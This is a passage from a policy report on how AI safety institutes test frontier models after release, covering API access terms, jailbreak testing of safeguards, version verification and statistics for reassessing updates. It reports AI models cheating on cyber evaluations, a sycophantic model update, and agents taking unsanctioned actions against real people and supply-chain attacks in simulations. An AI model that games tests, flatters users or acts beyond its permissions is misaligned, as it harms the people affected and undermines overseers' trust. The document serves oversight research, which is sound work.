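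The two companies gave testers more similar access than the table might suggest. OpenAI's testers could read a monitor's reasons for judging a response unsafe, and Anthropic's could see a classifier's score for how suspicious a response was. A person can learn more about a particular failure from written reasoning, but software can more easily compare scores over thousands of attempts, so live scores are especially useful for automated testing. Neither company has published an estimate of how much faster this access made the testers.

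A bigger difference is that Anthropic's account lacks figures. Whittaker's summary of the two accounts, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, gives a success rate, a repair time and a count of vulnerabilities for OpenAI but nothing comparable for Anthropic. Anthropic's account is good evidence that the institutes' findings changed the company's safeguards, since it names a redesign that took considerable work, but weak evidence of how much harder the safeguards became to break, because it doesn't give the time needed to break the old and new versions.

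The 2025 account describes some jailbreaks only as "universal" or "sophisticated". Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, so that developers and governments can discuss the risks in consistent terms. The four criteria are how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort it takes to use in an attack, and how easily someone could discover or obtain it.

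### Later models

The work continued after September 2025. That November, the AI Security Institute published tests of how Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 behaved. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Trajectory Labs later spent about five days trying this technique on Fable 5's safeguards and found no universal jailbreak, though it obtained some individual answers.

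Anthropic's later system cards contain more figures than its 2025 account, and the cards for Fable 5 and Opus 5 include UK AISI's findings in the institute's own words. The table covers three releases from 2026. In the capability tests, UK AISI counted how often the model completed a whole attack on a simulated company network with weak security and no active defenders.

| Release | UK AISI's test of abilities | UK AISI's test of cyber safeguards | Longest test of cyber safeguards by a contracted firm, where hours are given |
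|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | 6 of 10 attempts succeeded | Partial jailbreak; testing still under way at release | About 10 days by Trajectory Labs, on two methods |
| Opus 5, July | 8 of 10 attempts succeeded | None reported | About 100 hours by Trajectory Labs |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September | None reported | None reported | About 74 hours by Trajectory Labs |

UK AISI received early checkpoints of the June and July models and ran them on the same simulated networks, so it could compare each model with the previous ones. On a better-protected network with 23 steps, for example, Mythos 5 got as far as step 21 and Opus 5 as far as step 22, although Opus 5 completed fewer steps on average.

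Long-standing access did not guarantee enough time before a launch. UK AISI received the final version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, but described its results as interim findings from "a compressed testing window". It spent part of that time adapting its methods to long tasks. The institute warned that the hours it had needed did not measure how strong the safeguards were compared with others. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said before the launch that thousands of hours of testing by the US government, UK AISI and other organisations had produced no universal jailbreak. That is consistent with UK AISI's findings, but the institute's testers were still extending their attack when the model came out.

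Anthropic's own automated tests suggest the safeguards had improved. An attacking model completed 57 per cent of a set of short cyber tasks against Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards, and 5 per cent against Fable 5. It is unclear from these figures how much of the improvement came from the institutes' work, because Anthropic had also doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before launch.

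After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access to models and safeguards, with Anthropic's technical staff working alongside the testers. It also promised to share the safeguards it builds after a significant jailbreak, so that officials can test them independently. The promise of early access applies to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, so Anthropic can release smaller updates without providing it.

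Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports attacks on the cyber safeguards only by Anthropic and its contracted firms. Opus 5 had much the same safeguards as Fable 5, but Anthropic had changed them to allow searches for flaws in source code. Anthropic again relied on contracted firms for this testing with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, according to its September *System Card* (2026) for those models. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left UK AISI out of testing before a release.

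## Rolling access through an API: what the proposals require

OpenAI and Anthropic each settled their own terms with the institutes, and access varied from one release to the next. Under rolling API access, a developer and an institute would agree once on terms that cover every new version. Most proposals for access after release leave out the technical details, but the 2025 collaborations and research on auditing AI services show what a working arrangement would need.

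### The parts of a working arrangement

Testers first need credentials that keep working after launch. The developer also has to exempt their accounts from bans, as OpenAI did for UK AISI in 2025.

The institute also needs notice of each new version, preferably before customers get it, so that it can choose which tests to repeat and find staff to run them. Announcing new model names is not enough, because a model can change without being renamed. In April 2025 a training update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and the company withdrew the update within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that the name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested the model days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

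A version identifier would let testers link each finding to a particular version of the system. Every response would include a code that changes whenever the developer alters the weights, filters, settings or system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model).

For each version, testers need both a helpful-only model and the product with all its safeguards. The developer has to make a new helpful-only model each time it retrains the main one. Otherwise the institute's capability tests will measure the old model.

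Query limits have to be high enough for testers to get statistically valid results. Suppose a filter used to block 95 per cent of dangerous requests and now blocks 90 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5 per cent significance level, testers would need to send about 430 different requests to each version. Testing agents takes far more. The American testers limited o1 to 100 messages per attempt, so ten attempts at each of 40 tasks could take 40,000 messages. A 2026 EU regulation lets the European Commission specify a minimum speed and throughput when it demands access to a model.

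The institute then needs someone at the company to receive its findings, a secure way to send them and an agreed deadline for a reply. The two sides must also settle when the institute may publish. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) bars companies that sign it from delaying an outside evaluator's publication by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing the findings would make the danger materially worse.

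Finally, the developer should keep old versions available. If a model's score rises between April and August, the model may have improved, or the testers may have improved their own software. Running the August test on the April model would separate the two explanations. A similar rerun might also have explained the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lower machine-learning score in the o1 test. Charnock and colleagues add that outsiders need lasting access to the same model to replicate each other's results. Keeping old models available takes up hardware that the developer could use to serve customers.

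### How deep the access goes

An API can give testers much more access than customers get. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three aspects of access: what testers can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have.

With black-box access, testers send requests and read the responses, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings. Testers might see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next piece of text. Without these, they would have to estimate the probabilities from many repeated responses. They might also fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) to bring out abilities that its safety training hides. White-box access covers the whole model, including its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and its gradients (which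 show how small internal changes would alter the output).

The information a company shares can cover training data, the set-up of the released product, the company's own test results and its safeguards. The level of detail also varies. For test results, for example, a company might only confirm that an outsider's findings don't contradict its own, as OpenAI did for METR, or it might hand over full reports and transcripts.

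Charnock and colleagues combine the three aspects into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Main information | Time | Release it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, helpful-only versions, written reasoning, and filters on or off | System prompt, broad description of training data, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | A minor update, or a new model with low risk of large-scale harm |
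| AL2 | Grey-box, with fine-tuning, log-probabilities and filter responses | Settings and tool connections, methods of the company's own tests | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box, with direct access to the filters | Breakdown of training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | A step change in capability where the decision to release depends on the results, or a case where privacy tools make such access safe |

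The 2025 collaborations already included some AL2 access, since Anthropic's testers could see live classifier scores. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer all of AL2 now. White-box methods have worked best at exposing hidden behaviour in openly available models, but as of January 2026 no outside evaluators had tried them on a closed model.

The levels fit rolling access imperfectly because someone has to decide how large a change is before anyone has tested it, and at first only the developer knows enough to judge. If a company wrongly calls an update minor, the institute gets the shallowest access to a model that needed closer study. An institute could reduce this risk if it ran a few capability tests on every update and had the right to deeper access when the scores jumped.

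The levels also treat time as a single period for each evaluation. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days, although UK AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards ran from May to August 2025. That work covered several versions, so it is hard to count in days per model. Under a rolling arrangement, it matters more how early the institute receives each version and how long it can keep using it.

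### Who has proposed access after release

The agreements that CAISI announced in May 2026 already provide some of this access. They allow the government to assess models both before release and after deployment, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that developers also give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards. But permission to test after deployment does not guarantee that CAISI will get each new version through an API.

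In *Check Before Launch* (2026), Mike Sexton of Third Way, an American think tank, calls for compulsory vetting of frontier models, with evaluations that run continuously through development and after release. Either CAISI or private auditors licensed by the government could do the work. Sexton describes in some detail who should have authority over releases, but he doesn't describe what access the testers would have.

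The EU code is more specific about access. Companies that sign it agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to:

- the most capable version on the market for the risk in question
- its written reasoning, where available
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model.

Companies can provide this access through an API, on their own premises or in other ways. The duty does not apply to a model that counts as similarly safe or safer than one already assessed. Companies choose the evaluators using criteria they publish, so a government institute is not guaranteed to be among them. Still, these terms cover more parts of rolling access than the American proposals do.

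The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a memo by Mingyan Liu published in October, makes a narrower proposal than continuous access. It concerns Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026. Under the order, officials designate models above a classified threshold of cyber capability as covered frontier models, and ask participating developers for up to 30 days of access before the first outside release. Liu wants federally funded research centres to test the models in that period, which would make testing more independent, because the National Security Agency currently both helps set the threshold and decides which models meet it. The memo also calls for published criteria for the "trusted partners" who receive covered models early. It recommends rechecking those partners periodically but does not ask for continuing access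 to the models, so test results could still go out of date after release.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls for continuous assessment by evaluators who normally work on the company's premises. It says most outside tests still use checkpoints through an API, which makes it hard to judge how models interact with the company's internal systems.

### Three changes in one week

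Suppose a company changes its chat product three times in a week without renaming it. On Monday it rewrites the system prompt so that the model asks fewer questions before answering. On Wednesday it relaxes a biology filter that had been blocking students. On Friday it replaces the weights with a version trained further in laboratory science.

| Change | What testers could see through an API | What the company would need to disclose |
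|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Nothing, if the API leaves out the product's prompt; otherwise a change in behaviour without a clear cause | The old and new text, and which products use it |
| Filter | Fewer blocked requests on the protected version; nothing with the filters off | Whether it changed the threshold, the policy or the classifier itself |
| Weights | Different answers and test scores, if the tests cover the abilities that changed | That it retrained the model, on what kind of material, and whether it also updated the helpful-only version |

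Testers with access to the filter's scores could learn more about Wednesday's change. If the company had only moved the threshold, each text would get the same score as before, but more texts would pass. If the company had retrained the classifier, the scores would change.

The following week, the testers find that the product answers more of the dangerous biology questions than it used to. They can't determine why by testing only the protected version. The new weights may contain more biology knowledge, the filter may let more through, or the new prompt may have made the model less likely to refuse. Each of these three parts has an old and a new version, which makes eight combinations. Testers who can run all eight can measure the effect of each change separately. If the company has deleted the old weights, they can run only four.

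Changes that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Suppose a company loosens a filter and tests it on Wednesday with the old model. It correctly finds no problem, because the old model's answers are too poor to help anyone do damage. On Friday the company deploys a better model behind the same filter, and Wednesday's result no longer applies.

The EU code would require the company to disclose some of these changes, but perhaps not all. Companies that sign the code give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, including its system prompt. They must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case that the model's risks are acceptable. If the cause is a deliberate change, they must finish the update and a new risk assessment before customers get the changed model. Friday's retraining might require an update,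 but Monday's and Wednesday's changes might not if the company considered each one alone. The company must generally send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, so the AI Office might not learn of the smaller changes until long after the testers noticed their effects.

### Confirming which model is being served

All of this depends on the institute's interface leading to the same system that customers use. It may not, even if nobody intends to deceive, because companies release updates to some users before others, run experiments on part of their traffic and adapt products to different countries. A developer could also deliberately give testers a more cautious version. In either case, the institute might spend months studying a different system from the one the public uses.

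Outside audits have found such mismatches elsewhere in the market. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier study by Gao and colleagues in which a third of the audited services offering Llama, Meta's downloadable model, deviated from the reference weights. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined unofficial resellers of commercial models and found, for example, that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave statistically different answers from the official version. These studies show that substitution happens among hosting companies and resellers, but they are not evidence that frontier developers mislead government testers.

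The identifiers that developers now supply are not enough to show testers which version of a model they are using. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 responses from OpenAI's API between March and May 2026, using one fixed prompt and the same settings under six model names. They recorded the "system fingerprint", a code that OpenAI returned to identify the configuration behind each response. Four of the names included a date and supposedly referred to a fixed version, but even the most stable of these returned 37 different codes. The least stable of the six names returned 223. New hardware or server software could account for many of the codes, so the result does not show that OpenAI changed the models. But testers could not use the codes to recognise a particular version, and OpenAI's documentation now marks the feature as deprecated.

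An institute can itself check whether customers get the version it tested by sending the same harmless prompts to its test interface, with all safeguards on, and to an ordinary customer account. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) treats this kind of check as a hypothesis test. P_spec(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the advertised model gives response *y* to prompt *x*, and P_actual(*y*|*x*) is the same probability for the model the service actually runs. The auditor collects samples and tests the hypothesis that the two distributions are equal. For an institute, the version it tested takes the place of the advertised model.

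Neither a match nor a mismatch would be conclusive. *API-TAIL* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which different serving software changed a model's outputs even though the weights and settings stayed the same, so a mismatch may not mean that the model has changed. A match covers only the prompts that the auditor tried. *API-TAIL* also offers a method that needs only one response per prompt from the audited service, because it scores how probable the response is under the claimed model. To use it, the institute would need the probabilities that the tested model assigns to a given text, which is another reason to ask for more than black-box access.

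Stronger proof requires the developer's help. Ristea and Mavroudis describe cryptographic attestation, in which the model runs inside a protected part of the hardware. The system records the exact weights and configuration at start-up, then signs each response with a key tied to that record. Any change produces a different record, which the institute can check without seeing the weights. With the three changes, the institute would know at once that something had changed on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, but it would still need the company to explain what. The method fails if the company controls the whole attestation system and sets it up dishonestly. Running it at commercial scale would also take hardware and key management that AI services do not yet have.

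For now, Ristea and Mavroudis suggest outside monitoring with two sets of test prompts. One set would be public, so that anyone could repeat a check. The auditor would keep the other private and replace it over time. If a company tuned a new version to imitate the old one on the public prompts, the private ones might still reveal the difference. The monitoring traffic would also have to look like ordinary use, so that the company could not recognise it and treat it differently.

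### Security, secrecy and staff time

Companies have good reason to be wary of such an arrangement, because a helpful-only model will assist with a cyberattack if someone steals the login or a tester abuses it, and credentials that stay active all year could be stolen or abused at any time. Charnock and colleagues reply that an API keeps the weights on the company's servers, and that companies can log what testers do, restrict each person to what the job requires and use accounts that expire. Standing access could continue even with expiring accounts if the company left the protected version open all year and unlocked the helpful-only version for each round of tests. But the agreement would have to oblige the company to unlock that version on request, or the institute would again need permission for each round.

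Deeper access can also leak trade secrets. For example, a skilled analyst can use log-probabilities to work out parts of a model's internal design. Testers who work with several companies may also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another, and confidentiality agreements protect documents better than they protect what people remember. Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose contractual cooling-off periods for evaluators who work in a company's offices, where secrets are more exposed. The same rule could apply to institute staff who leave for a rival developer.

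The workload for a developer's staff is easier to reduce. Charnock and colleagues recommend standard terms and a single liaison who coordinates the evaluation. Under a rolling agreement, the two sides would negotiate those terms once, and software could add each ordinary release to the institute's interface automatically. Engineers would still have to make helpful-only versions and explain changes. A company that updates its products every week could reasonably ask to do this work only for changes above an agreed size, but someone would again have to judge which changes qualify.

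Testers worry that the company can read their questions. It might train the model on them, deliberately or by accident, which would raise the model's scores without making it safer. The questions could also reveal which threats a government takes most seriously. Repeated testing makes both problems worse, because the institute sends the same questions through the company's servers with every new version. Under the EU code, companies may use evaluators' results only to assess and reduce serious risks, and may not train on the test traffic without permission. An institute would find it hard to check whether a company had complied, so it would still need to replace some of its questions regularly.

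Companies and testers have conflicting interests in logging, because the logs that protect a company against misuse of a helpful-only model also expose the testers' questions. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of hardware, and cryptographic proofs might eventually let each side keep its secrets, but Charnock and colleagues think these tools must first become more efficient and easier to operate. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends giving a strengthened CAISI its own secure computing for evaluations of proprietary models. If a developer installed its model there, CAISI could keep its questions private, but the developer would have to deliver a new copy after every update and trust the government to protect the weights.

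## Reassessing only what an update has changed

Rolling access would give an institute every new version of a model, but few institutes have the staff to test each one from scratch. In difference-focused reassessment, testers compare an updated model with the last version they tested fully, and repeat the full assessment only if the comparison shows a large enough change.

### How the comparison works

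The developer first states what it has changed, such as the weights, a filter or the tools the model can use. The testers then run a small fixed set of tasks on the old and new versions under the same conditions. If the results differ by more than a threshold they chose beforehand, for example five percentage points, they start a full assessment. Otherwise they record the result and wait for the next update.

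The developer's statement also helps the testers choose extra tests. If the model has gained a web browser, they can try to hijack it through web pages. If the developer has changed the safeguards, they can repeat attacks that worked before. OpenAI does this itself with regression tests, which check that a new version has not lost an earlier fix. It ran them on GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, using jailbreaks from earlier testing. On a set of cyber jailbreak tests, it found that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. New attacks would be a better check than repeated ones, as with OpenAI's monitors in 2025.

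Testers should run the fixed set of tests after every update, because a company that reports an improvement in programming may not know that the model has also become better at planning a cyberattack.

Equal conditions means the same prompts, tools, time and computing budget for both versions, so testers need the old model, not just its old score. They also have to put equal effort into adapting their software to each version. If they spend a week adapting it to the new version and test the old one with last year's software, part of the difference in results will come from their own work.

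The computing budget needs care because UK AISI found that agents solve more tasks when testers raise it. Suppose the old version solves a typical task on 20 per cent of independent attempts and the new one on 30 per cent. With one attempt per task, the gap is 10 points. With five attempts, the old version solves 67 per cent of tasks at least once and the new one 83 per cent, a gap of 16 points. With ten attempts, the scores are 89 and 97 per cent, a gap of 8 points. If a gap of 12 points triggered a full assessment, only the test with five attempts would lead to one. Testers can reduce the risk of missing a change by comparing the versions at several budgets and acting on the largest gap.

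A new version may also score higher than the old one because it cheats more often, even if its hacking skills have not improved. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore have to read some of the transcripts, even when scoring is automated.

### How many tasks it takes

A small test set saves work, but it may be too small to distinguish a real change from luck. Suppose the old version can solve 30 per cent of the tasks in some field and the new one 40 per cent. The testers use a two-sided test at the 5 per cent significance level and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise. If each version attempts a separate set of tasks, the number needed per version is approximately

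*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. With *p*₁ = 0.3 and *p*₂ = 0.4, the answer is about 353 tasks per version, or 706 runs in all.

The testers can save more than half of those runs by giving both versions the same tasks. Tasks that both versions solve, or that both fail, then reveal nothing about which is better, and only the remaining tasks count. Let *b* be the share of tasks that only the new version solves, and *c* the share that only the old one solves. The formula becomes

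*n* = [1.96√(*b* + *c*) + 0.84√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²)]² / (*b* − *c*)²

If *b* is 15 per cent and *c* is 5 per cent, the rise is again 10 points, but about 154 tasks are enough. Running both versions on them takes 308 runs.

Detecting smaller changes takes far more tasks. The testers would need about 625 tasks to detect a rise of 5 points if the two versions still disagreed on 20 per cent of them. With only 40 shared tasks, as in the American cyber test of o1, the smallest rise they could reliably detect would be about 19 points, and only if the new version still solved every task that the old one had. o1's 10-point lead in that test amounted to four tasks and could have been luck.

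With 154 shared tasks and a 5-point trigger, a real rise of 10 points would lead to a full assessment about nine times in ten, but a real rise of exactly 5 points would do so only about half the time. An update that changed nothing would still cause a false alarm in roughly one comparison in ten. If the testers compared five separate fields, they would get at least one false alarm after about 40 per cent of such updates. Raising the trigger would reduce false alarms, but the testers would miss more real changes.

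Repeating each task helps because a model may solve it on one attempt and fail on the next. In the tests behind its trends report, UK AISI usually ran each task ten times per model. Repeated runs only show how the model does on that task, so they can't replace testing it on different ones. UK AISI has also released optstop, an open-source tool that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough. A large change would then need fewer runs than a small one.

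### When small changes add up

Comparing each update with the version before it can miss a large change that arrives in small steps. Suppose the trigger is 5 points, the testers can measure scores exactly, and the developer releases eight updates that each raise the score by 4 points. No update reaches the trigger, so the institute never does a full assessment, even though the score has risen by 32 points, from 30 per cent to 62 per cent.

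The solution is to compare each update with the last fully tested version. The first update is then 4 points above the baseline and the second is 8 points above, so the second triggers a full assessment and becomes the new baseline. If updates continue at the same pace, the fourth, sixth and eighth will also trigger full assessments, and the institute will have skipped a full assessment for only half of the updates. Difference-focused reassessment saves the most work when updates change little, and much less when a model is improving quickly.

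A company that releases updates every few weeks will divide a year's progress into many small changes, even if it doesn't plan to.

### What the EU code requires

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU code of practice that covers the most advanced models, contains a version of this method. Companies that sign the code run "lighter-touch model evaluations", which can be automated, at trigger points throughout a model's life. Each company chooses its trigger points and must justify them. They might be dates, stages of development, amounts of training computation, or wider access or new tools for the model. Depending on the results, the company may have to test more broadly or carry out a full risk assessment, in which it can reuse any earlier work that still applies.

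The code also lists reasons why an earlier assessment may no longer be good enough. One is a material change in what the model can do, through "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute" (the computing power a model uses while answering). Serious incidents and near misses are also reasons. Better testing methods are another if they suggest the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate, so a company may have to reassess a model it has not changed.

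A company may skip some of its duties, including outside evaluation, for what the code calls a "similarly safe or safer model". To qualify, a new version must meet these conditions in comparison with a reference model:

- its scores on light benchmarks, both of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, are no higher, "within a negligible margin of error"
- the company foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur
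- the company knows of no other difference, for example in the safeguards, that could be expected to increase the risk materially.

The reference model must normally have had a full assessment. A company therefore can't move the baseline through a chain of small, untested updates, which largely solves the problem of the eight updates. The rule is weaker because models that were on the market before the code's publication can also serve as references, and because companies may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.

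The code gives no figures for "material", "minor" or "negligible", so the company makes the first judgement about which applies. It also runs the light tests. The European AI Office sees the company's reasons in the model report and can ask for more samples of the model's responses in the tests, but it does not run its own comparison for each update.

The six-monthly reports to the AI Office are a fallback, but a lot can change between two of them. According to *How Claude Mythos And GPT-5.5 Quietly Rewrote The Math On Cyber Defense*, UK AISI estimated early in 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling about every five months. At that rate, the length would multiply by about 2.3 in six months.

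### What the companies' own frameworks require

The companies' frameworks used to contain numerical rules for retesting based on effective compute, which combines the amount of computing used to train a model with gains from better training methods. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

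Under its rule, Anthropic measured the increase in compute from the last comprehensively assessed model, so a series of small updates could add up to trigger a new assessment. The six-month limit covered improvements that the compute measure might miss.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how the original policy matched levels of capability with required safeguards, and how Anthropic substantially rewrote it in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, leaves more to judgement. In it, Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It now publishes Risk Reports on the overall safety of its models at the time of publication. In its recommendations for the whole industry, it suggests that a developer might cover a broad category of models with a single analysis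 instead of a new one for each release. That would save a lot of work on minor updates, but someone would still have to check that each new model belonged in the category.

The current policy includes some numbers in its threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It is also met if AI progress reaches "double the rate of progress" expected without much help from AI, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The second test also requires Anthropic to see twice its fastest earlier progress, measured over at least three generations of models. Such a long baseline makes a series of small updates less likely to escape notice. But the threshold determines when Anthropic needs stronger protections, not which update an outside tester should examine.

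OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, covers incremental updates that bring an unexpectedly significant increase in capability, and changes in deployment that make an earlier report inapplicable. OpenAI has to test an update to learn whether the increase is unexpectedly large, so the rule works only if the company runs at least a short test on every update.

The framework's highest level for cybersecurity is "Critical". According to OpenAI, a model reaches it either by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack "against hardened targets given only a high level desired goal". OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High", and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra at "Critical". Since there is no higher level, further increases in cyber ability can't change a "Critical"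 rating, however large they are.

### UK AISI's cyber tests in 2026

UK AISI repeatedly ran the same cyber tests on new models in 2026. Several of these tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack in a long series of steps. In April the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

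The model later changed without getting a new name. The first version that UK AISI tested completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer checkpoint in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. If both versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 37 per cent of the time. UK AISI would have needed about 40 attempts per version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 60 per cent. The newer checkpoint also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten, which is better evidence of a real improvement.

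Short tasks gave a clear signal to reassess one of OpenAI's models that spring. On UK AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent, up from 52.4 per cent for GPT-5.4, according to gentic news in *GPT-5.5 Ties Claude Mythos in Enterprise Cyber Attack Tests, AISI Finds*. A rise of 19 points would exceed any reasonable trigger for a full assessment. That assessment would have been justified, because GPT-5.5 also became the second model to complete The Last Ones.

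UK AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's authority on cyber defence. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It is better protected than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a route for the model to find. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, compares three OpenAI models on it. The times and costs in the table come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

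| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that beat the range | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to succeed | None succeeded | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost of a success | None succeeded | $429 | $168 |

UK AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results measure the models' abilities rather than what the public can do with the released products. Nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. The error makes it harder to judge whether the models could break in from outside, but it matters less for comparing versions.

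Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports, from the institute's findings, that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different prompts. The true difference between Sol and the Astra models may therefore be smaller than the difference between no successes and a perfect record.

### Would a short test have caught the jump?

The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in the same two ways, with short individual challenges and with longer scenarios that combine several skills. It reports the results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

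| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short challenges: network attacks | 94% | 100% | 6 |
| Short challenges: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% | 15 |
| Short challenges: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% | 1 |
| Longer scenarios | 27% | 59% | 32 |

With a 5-point trigger, two of the three groups of short challenges would have led to a full assessment. A short test could therefore have warned an institute that something had changed, provided it had enough tasks to rule out chance. It would have been a poor measure of how much had changed, because Sol was already close to the maximum score on two of the groups. An institute that tested only the models' ability to avoid detection would have seen almost no change.

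The short challenges on network attacks and on exploiting flaws could not have shown any improvement in the next update, GPT-6.2 Astra, because GPT-6 Astra had already scored 100 per cent on both. Nor could the success rate on Zero Energy, where both models succeeded in every completed run. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra took 64 per cent less time than GPT-6 Astra and cost 61 per cent less, which would matter to an attacker with many targets. A difference test should record time and cost as well as success, and testers should replace tasks that every new model solves.

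The results also support putting one or two long tests in the short set. When an old version always fails and a new one always succeeds, four runs of each are enough to show a difference at the 5 per cent significance level. Four successful runs on Zero Energy would cost about $1,700, based on the median for GPT-6 Astra. Building the range took months, but using it again is cheap and fairly quick. UK AISI tested a pre-release GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, and OpenAI published the model's system card on 17 November.

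Those runs would all be on one network, however, so they could show that the new version reliably beats that network but not how it would do against others. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, while UK AISI found that the model could defeat a network with many standard protections. Both results may be right, since the targets differed and UK AISI's models had a head start.

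### Changes that nobody thought to measure

A comparison can only find changes in what the testers measure. This is the main objection to reassessing only what an update has changed, and OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how serious it can be.

OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they described harmful plans or false beliefs. OpenAI explained the following week that its usual tests had looked good before launch, and that the small number of users who received the new version in a trial had seemed to like it. A few expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead.

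OpenAI had made several changes to the model's training that individually looked beneficial. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have rewarded agreeable answers. OpenAI thought the changes might together have caused the problem. An accurate list of the changes would still have given outside testers little reason to look for flattery.

A difference test of hacking and biology would almost certainly have found nothing either. A full assessment might also have missed the problem if it had only added more tests of the same kinds. The expert testers came closest to finding it because they talked to the model freely and could notice things no one had asked them to score.

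The EU code requires companies to include open-ended tests for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties" in a full assessment. The light tests at trigger points don't have to meet that standard, so a company can approve a small update without anyone exploring it freely. An institute could add a few hours of unscripted use to every comparison. The testers should not know which version is which, so they don't find differences just because they expect them. Their impressions would be hard to turn into a numerical trigger, but two or three people independently reporting that one version seemed odd would be a good reason to investigate.

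UK AISI has also found new behaviour by accident. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, it discovered that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. In September it published a new evaluation of unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which target software or services that others depend on. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out these attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Testers can compare model versions on a behaviour once they know about it, but to discover it, someone usually has to examine what a model did as well as its score.

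The scores show that the Astra models succeeded on Zero Energy, for instance, but UK AISI learned how by studying the runs. The models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

### Auditing some updates at random

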